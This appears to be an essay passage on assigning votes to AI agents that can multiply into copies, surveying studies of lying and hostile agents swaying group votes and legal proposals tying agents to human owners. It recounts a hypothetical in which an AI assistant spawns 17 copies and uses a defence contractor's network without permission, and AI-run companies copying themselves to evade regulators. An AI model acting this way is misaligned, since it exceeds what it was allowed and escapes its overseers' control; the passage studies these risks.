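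In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how a liar's statements affect a group's vote by leaving the liar's own ballot out of the count. Five agents each saw part of a story in which someone moves an object several times, and they had to work out where it ended up. The researchers ran 120 stories on each of three models (GPT-5.5, Grok-4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro), once with five honest agents and once with a liar among them.

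They counted only the other four agents' votes. At least three of the four were right in 72.5 percent of the 360 honest runs, but in only 14.2 percent of the runs with a liar. About half of the failures with a liar ended in a majority for the wrong place, and the rest in no agreement. Because the count already excluded the liar's vote, a rule that took that vote away would not have prevented any of these failures.

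Part of the fall may have come from the loss of true evidence rather than from the lie itself, because the liar was always an agent that had seen where the object ended up. But when Yan and colleagues removed the liar partway through, honest agents kept repeating the false story.

### Telling agents that the voices are copies

If copies persuade others because they seem independent, labelling them as copies might make them less persuasive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested this with news reports in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, backed by one report or by three identical reports from different outlets. In some cases they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story.

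| Model | Accepts the claim after one report | After three copies | After three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note made no significant difference to the two smaller models. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it so strictly that it gave three labelled copies less weight than a single report. When the three reports used different wording and the note described them as rewrites of one story, the model still accepted 36 percent of the claims. Dee could therefore make a label less effective by having each copy word its argument differently.

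Putting all the copies under one name worked better for the smallest model. When the three reports came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, but Phi-4 still accepted 62 percent. Listing Dee's agents under Dee's name might have a similar effect in a discussion, but Metales and colleagues tested news reports, not agents that can reply.

Changing how the group decides seems to help little. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge with access to the original material.

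*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false information to some or all members of five-agent groups and compared voting with consensus on 382 questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy under voting fell from 82.7 percent with no misinformed agents to 74.9 percent with two and 65.4 percent with five. Under consensus, the corresponding figures were 85.3, 73.6 and 66.5 percent. Two misinformed agents can't outvote three who agree, so they must have either persuaded someone or tipped questions on which the others were already split, but the accuracy figures don't show which.

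### Blocking a decision

Ballots matter more when a group needs a large majority. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked eight honest agents, all running Qwen3-14B, to agree on a number. They added one to four hostile agents and ran each version 25 times. A run ended when two thirds of all the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision. The hostile agents mostly kept the group from agreeing and rarely steered it to a bad number.

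The voting rule could explain much of this. If hostile agents always vote to continue, six of the eight honest agents must vote to stop when there is one hostile agent, and all eight must when there are three. If the three had to share one vote, six would again be enough, so restricting copies' votes could make a real difference here.

The hostile agents also proposed numbers and argued for them, however, which may have kept the honest agents from converging. Berdoz and colleagues had no runs in which hostile agents could only speak or only vote, so their results can't separate the effects of speaking and voting. Even in runs with no hostile agents, mentioning that some might be present cut the rate of successful agreement from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

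### Agents that vote on their own laws

In simulated societies, agents are also affected by their own decisions. *Project Sid* (2024) placed agents in the video game Minecraft, where 25 of them paid taxes and voted on tax law. Three influencers outside this group campaigned for or against taxes. The researchers ran four simulations per condition.

Voters followed the influencers whether they argued for or against the tax. In one run with anti-tax influencers, voters lowered the tax, and average payments fell from 20 to 9 percent of what agents owned. When the researchers kept the law fixed regardless of how the agents voted, payments stayed the same. The influencers therefore changed what agents paid by getting voters to change the law, apparently without voting themselves.

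*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is unusual because it varies who decides. Five agents share a fishery and write their own laws as short programs. In the harshest version, the fishery can't feed all five. Rehm ran this version 40 times, five times on each of eight models. In one run under majority vote, the group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. When a single agent could pass laws alone, the group did so in six runs, but the difference could be due to chance.

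The single ruler approved every proposal to exile a member, while majorities approved 3.4 percent of them. Exiled agents don't count as starved, so the ruler's better score is weak evidence of whether the exiled were treated fairly.

How a proposal was presented also affected the vote. In a separate test, agents approved the same exile law 8 percent of the time when a preview named the victim, and 55 percent of the time when the exile would happen only in a later round. Whoever writes the ballot may therefore change more votes than a bloc of copies could add.

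### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares votes per agent, per principal and per unit of stake, and no published study appears to have done so. Most give each agent one vote, as *NomicLaw* (2025) does when its agents choose among proposed legal rules. *AgentCity* (2026) points out that GEDI, an earlier comparison of voting methods for AI agents, included only sincere voters and no hostile blocs. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that instead weights votes by reputation.

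The attackers in these studies mostly follow fixed instructions and have no owner with money to spend, so the results can't show how Dee would respond to a new voting rule. The results also don't transfer easily from one model to another. Two of the models that Huang and colleagues tested were right about the same 85 percent of the facts, but under pressure one abandoned 25 percent of those correct answers and the other abandoned 80 percent.

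A direct test could give each of 12 principals one agent, different evidence and a different amount of money, and then give one principal six extra copies of its agent. The extra copies would listen silently in half the runs and join the discussion in the other half. Every agent would vote at the end, and the researchers would count the same ballots per agent, per principal and per token. Comparing these counts would show how much the extra ballots changed the result. The researchers could then measure the effect of the copies' part in the discussion by comparing the runs where they spoke with the runs where they were silent. Some votes should be on questions with a right answer, and others on how to divide money among the principals.

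The researchers would also need runs in which everyone knows the voting rule in advance and principals can pay for more copies. A principal whose copies share one vote might stop making them, or might use them all for persuasion. Each version would need about 390 runs to reliably detect a change in a side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, compared with the 25 that Berdoz and colleagues used.

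## Legal proposals for tying each agent to a human

If votes go to principals, Dee has one vote however many copies Dee runs. But whoever counts the votes must know that all seven copies work for Dee, and Dee has an incentive not to disclose this. Legal scholars and lawmakers have proposed registers and new kinds of company that would link each agent to a human. Most of them want to establish whom to sue when an agent causes harm, not to allocate votes.

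### Eighteen agents or one

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose AI assistant, a future version of Claude, offers to speed up the internet connection. Someone accepts, and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself. Some measure the network, others consult a service that runs on GPT-7, and small, cheap Qwen agents probe the router and nearby access points. Three months later, the FBI comes to the door because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs show that an agent named "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

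Arbel and colleagues separate two problems in deciding whether the assistant and its 17 copies are one agent or 18. Thin identity connects an agent's action to a human principal, much as banks must know which customer is behind an account. Thick identity identifies an agent with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the agent as well as its owner. They think the law needs both, because an owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does. If a Walmart employee killed people for private reasons, it would make little sense to hold only Walmart liable.

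The paper is about liability and proposes no voting rule, but each kind of identity suggests one. Thin identity suggests one vote per human, so the household would have one vote and the copies none of their own. Thick identity suggests one vote per set of coherent goals, which would be a poor way to share power. If Dee told one copy to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, Dee would have two votes. If Ada's and Ben's agents had the same goals, Ada and Ben might have to share one vote.

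### Companies that humans own and AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues think a new type of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, could supply both kinds of identity. AI agents would run it, and its human owners would have to disclose their ownership. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. The owners would give a cryptographic key to an AI manager, and the law would treat whatever the manager signed with that key as an act of the A-corp.

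The manager could also give other agents tokens that grant limited permissions. In the internet example, one token might let a copy inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might let a different copy spend up to $100. A national register would list each A-corp's owners and public keys, so a bank or shop could check a signature in milliseconds.

A group could use similar tokens for ballots, although the paper doesn't suggest this. Dee's A-corp would receive one token, good for one ballot on one proposal. Any of the seven copies could use it, even if that copy no longer existed the next day.

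Voting would require more of the register than liability does, because the register would have to show which participating A-corps share an owner before votes are counted. After an accident, an investigator can take months to trace one agent to its owner. An A-corp's credentials would normally hide its owner's name from the other party to a deal, just as a shop sees that a payment card is valid while the bank knows whose it is. A group could preserve this privacy by using tags like Semaphore's, which show that two ballots come from the same person without identifying them.

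The register would provide thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on an argument about scarce resources:

1. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal.
2. AI agents would hold these resources through A-corps.
3. An agent with full control of an A-corp could spend everything on its own goals. The manager therefore has a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals.
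4. A-corps whose managers trust the wrong agents lose their money, can't pay for computing power and close.
5. Those that survive behave like single agents with stable goals, and the law can deter them by threatening to take their assets.

Suppose a manager is trying to book the flight to Istanbul, and the copy that prefers Copenhagen offers to help. The manager might let it research car services to the airport but not let it handle money. If the copy proves reliable, the manager can give it more to do.

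No A-corps exist, so this argument is untested. It is plausible for a company that has to support itself with its own income, and weaker for one whose owner keeps funding it. It also assumes that agents can't easily get resources elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough, so they want the law to require agents to register before they act in public and businesses to check that registration. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

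The main weakness for voting is that an A-corp can be coherent without being independent of other A-corps. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty, who are both happy if either gets what she wants. Punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, and Anna will gladly take the blame. They say their scheme can handle copies that care about each other's success, as long as the copies belong to the same A-corp. If Dee's copies ran seven A-corps with one vote each, they could cast seven identical votes, and each A-corp would still look perfectly coherent.

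### Companies that multiply

Arbel and colleagues doubt that agents would create an A-corp for every copy, because each would need registration and capital, and the extra companies would make business harder. They point out that AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to deal with customers. But AT&T has no reason to, and if each subsidiary had a vote on who received $1 million, the cost of registering more might seem small.

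Agents may also multiply to escape punishment. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a paper by Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of AI-run companies, which they call M-corps, registering in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. If regulators pursued one, the group would file court challenges, move assets to sister companies and create new companies to hold the assets. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack in which the false identities are registered companies with the right to sue.

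Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national register that gives each agent something like a licence plate, linked to a human supervisor. Arbel and colleagues want named humans and a register too, but they rely more on the company's incentives. They would give owners limited liability, at least at first, to encourage registration, and they expect the threat of losing assets to deter AI managers from misconduct. That threat is weak if the company moves its assets to a sister company before the court rules.

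Requiring every company to have an accountable human does not limit how many companies one human can answer for. If Dee were the accountable human for 1,000 M-corps, all of them would comply. To give Dee only one vote, a group would have to count the humans on the register rather than the companies.

### What lawmakers have proposed

No AI system has legal personhood yet, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Where the law recognises decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), it recognises the organisation and not any AI inside it, and people still have to register the organisation. But an AI may already be able to run a company in practice. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who showed that anyone could give an algorithm legal personality through a limited liability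 company.

At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, Markovic reports, but these bans would do little against M-corps, which are ordinary companies run by software. The bans probably wouldn't stop a DAO from counting agents' votes either, since a private group can choose its own voting rules. In California, since January 2026, people who develop, modify or use an AI can't defend against a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but this helps victims only once they have found the person responsible.

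Delaware is considering a company form similar to the A-corp. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), an unnumbered draft from 2 June, would let approved applicants test an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, for up to two years. The draft has cleared a legislative subcommittee, according to Markovic. To become law, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house. Its main rules on ownership are:

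- Each AIC has exactly one owner, and one AIC may not own another.
- The owner must supply a minimum amount of capital, which the Secretary of State will set, and the AIC pays $1,000 a year in tax.
- A certificate names the owner, and a sale takes effect only when an amended certificate names the new one.
- A named individual represents the owner.

These rules would clearly record who owns each AIC, but they would be poor at identifying the humans behind the owner. Only companies and other organisations may apply for the test, so the owner on the certificate would never be a person. The certificate also omits the representative's name, which goes to the AIC's registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for it. The representative could also be an employee with no stake in the business. If Dee set up seven ordinary companies and each owned one AIC, the certificates would show seven different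 owners. Federal law wouldn't fill this gap, because companies formed in the United States are currently exempt from a rule on reporting their owners, as Arbel and colleagues note.

If each AIC had a vote, overturning a 100-vote lead would take 101 AICs and cost $101,000 a year in tax, plus capital that the buyer could later recover. The tax is far more than 101 Ethereum wallets would cost, but only about a tenth of a $1 million prize. During the test, a committee would have to approve each new use of AI, which would make it hard to create 101 AICs just before a vote. A permanent law without this step would offer less protection.

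Supporters of the plan argue that a register with gaps is better than none. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, warn that the activity will otherwise move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that both have an interest in the plan, since one is the official who would run it and the other founded the firm building it.

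Argentina may go further by allowing companies without people behind them, which its current law does not allow, according to El Cronista. In 2026 President Javier Milei's government proposed a category of non-human corporation, and in December Markovic still described it as a proposal. Gadget Review's *Argentina Wants AI Robots to Run Non-Human Corporations* reports that human shareholders would be optional. If so, some of these companies might have no human principal to count. Another bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies but includes rules on identifying companies' real owners.

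### One agent per citizen

In a public election, the state already knows who its citizens are, so it could give each one an agent and wouldn't need to trace agents back to their owners. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes this to make direct democracy practical. Each agent would learn its owner's political views, values and spending priorities, then read every bill and vote as the owner would. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their agents and vote in person whenever they liked. Dee could still run seven agents, but only one would have the right to cast Dee's vote.

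Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer who represents a client and knows the subject better than the client does. The proposal assumes that developers will first solve problems such as errors and bias. How many errors they would have to eliminate depends on whether the errors favor one side. Suppose 51 percent of citizens support a law, and 5 percent of agents vote against their owners' wishes. If the mistakes are equally common on both sides, the law still passes with 50.9 percent. If only supporters' agents make mistakes, it fails with 46 percent. Mistakes are more likely to favor one side if millions of citizens rely on the same model.

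Lavi worries about populism, privacy and power even if the agents are reliable. People may choose carelessly when they aren't responsible for carrying out a decision, and anyone who spreads false information online could mislead the agents too. Lavi suggests protecting basic principles with a constitution that is hard to change, and perhaps letting citizens choose their agents' sources.

Lavi's answers on privacy are less convincing. Lavi argues that armies and banks already keep secrets on computers, that people care less about political privacy than they used to, and that they may need it less once power is widely shared. But a secret ballot also protects people from their employers and relatives. An agent that can predict its owner's vote on any question reveals more than a list of past votes, because someone who copied it could ask it how the owner would vote next year.

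Lavi's main worry is that the system requires powerful people to build it and then step aside. Lavi defends working on it anyway with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the system is unlikely to be adopted but has no chance if nobody develops it. Whoever maintained the agents would also need close supervision, because a single software update could change millions of votes.

### Who counts as the principal

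Outside public elections, a group has to decide who the principal is, and this can be unclear even if everyone registers honestly. The group could use a simple rule, either one vote per registered company or one vote per human owner.

| Situation | Votes per registered company | Votes per human owner |
|---|---|---|
| Dee owns a company with six subsidiaries | 7 | 1 |
| Dee owns one A-corp and pays six people to own six more on paper | 7 | 7 |
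| Ada, Ben and Eli own one A-corp together | 1 | 3 |
| Dee's A-corp hires six sub-agents | 1 | 1 |
| An AI-run company has no owner | 1 | 0 |

**Subsidiaries.** *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) points out that companies can split, merge and own one another, and that people can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. A group of people can avoid this problem by giving companies no votes, but a consortium of companies has to give votes to its members. It might give one vote to each set of companies under common control, which it would have to define. If control meant owning more than half the shares, Dee could keep exactly half of each subsidiary and give the rest to friends, and each subsidiary would get its own vote.

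The consortium could instead divide each company's vote among its owners in proportion to their shares. If Dee owned 60 percent of a company that owned half of another, Dee would have 0.3 of the second company's vote. This removes the cut-off, but if Dee wholly owned seven companies, Dee would still have seven votes unless the consortium also limited each person to one vote.

**Nominal owners.** *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that legal personhood for AI could let humans hide behind "synthetic fronts". Dee could instead hide behind humans by paying six people to own A-corps on paper. Hoel and Aguirre admit they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human.

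The risk of a lawsuit might put off some nominal owners, but limited liability means they could usually lose only what was in the A-corp, which Dee would have put there. Few people would have a reason to sue an A-corp that only voted. Dee would also risk a legal owner emptying the A-corp's account or closing it, but could keep very little money there. As with the puppeteered accounts on Idena, the register would list seven real people while one person controlled their votes.

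Hoel and Aguirre's requirement that a human actually control the agent is a better test than a name on a form. Officials could check who pays for the agent's computing power, who can change its instructions and who receives its profits. These checks would catch carelessly disguised ownership, but a nominal owner could pass all three and still secretly follow someone else's orders.

**An agent that serves several people.** If votes go to companies, Ada, Ben and Eli would get more votes by registering three A-corps than by sharing one, so the rule is not split-proof. If each human owner has a vote, their shared agent can cast three ballots, which can differ if the owners disagree. But Dee could then get six extra votes by giving six strangers 1 percent each of a single A-corp, which would be cheaper than setting up six more. Counting each person once, however many agents they share, doesn't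 prevent this, because the strangers are different people. To prevent it, the group would have to check that each co-owner had personally chosen how to vote.

Suppose Ada's agent hires one of Dee's agents as a sub-agent to study a proposal and cast Ada's ballot. The vote should count as Ada's, because her agent supplied the token. In an A-corp, investigators can use signatures to trace each permission back to the main key, and ballots could be made traceable in the same way. Investigators could then see who authorised a ballot, but not who influenced it. Dee's agent could give Ada's agent a slanted summary, or vote No against instructions, and Ada might not find out until after the result.

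**An agent with no principal.** *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes requiring a registered DAO to have an accountable human before it can take consequential actions. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC loses its owner if the owner dissolves or goes bankrupt, and an AIC without an owner must close. Its vote could end at the same time, which makes sense when the business it served no longer exists.

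The rule is harder to defend if the agent has interests of its own. Arbel and colleagues expect humans to keep the power to vote and to use it to regulate AI. Schwitzgebel's 200 duplicates would then have no vote. Giving them human guardians would help only if the guardians voted as the duplicates wished. Under a rule that counts each human once, a guardian of ten duplicates would have one vote to represent all ten and the guardian.
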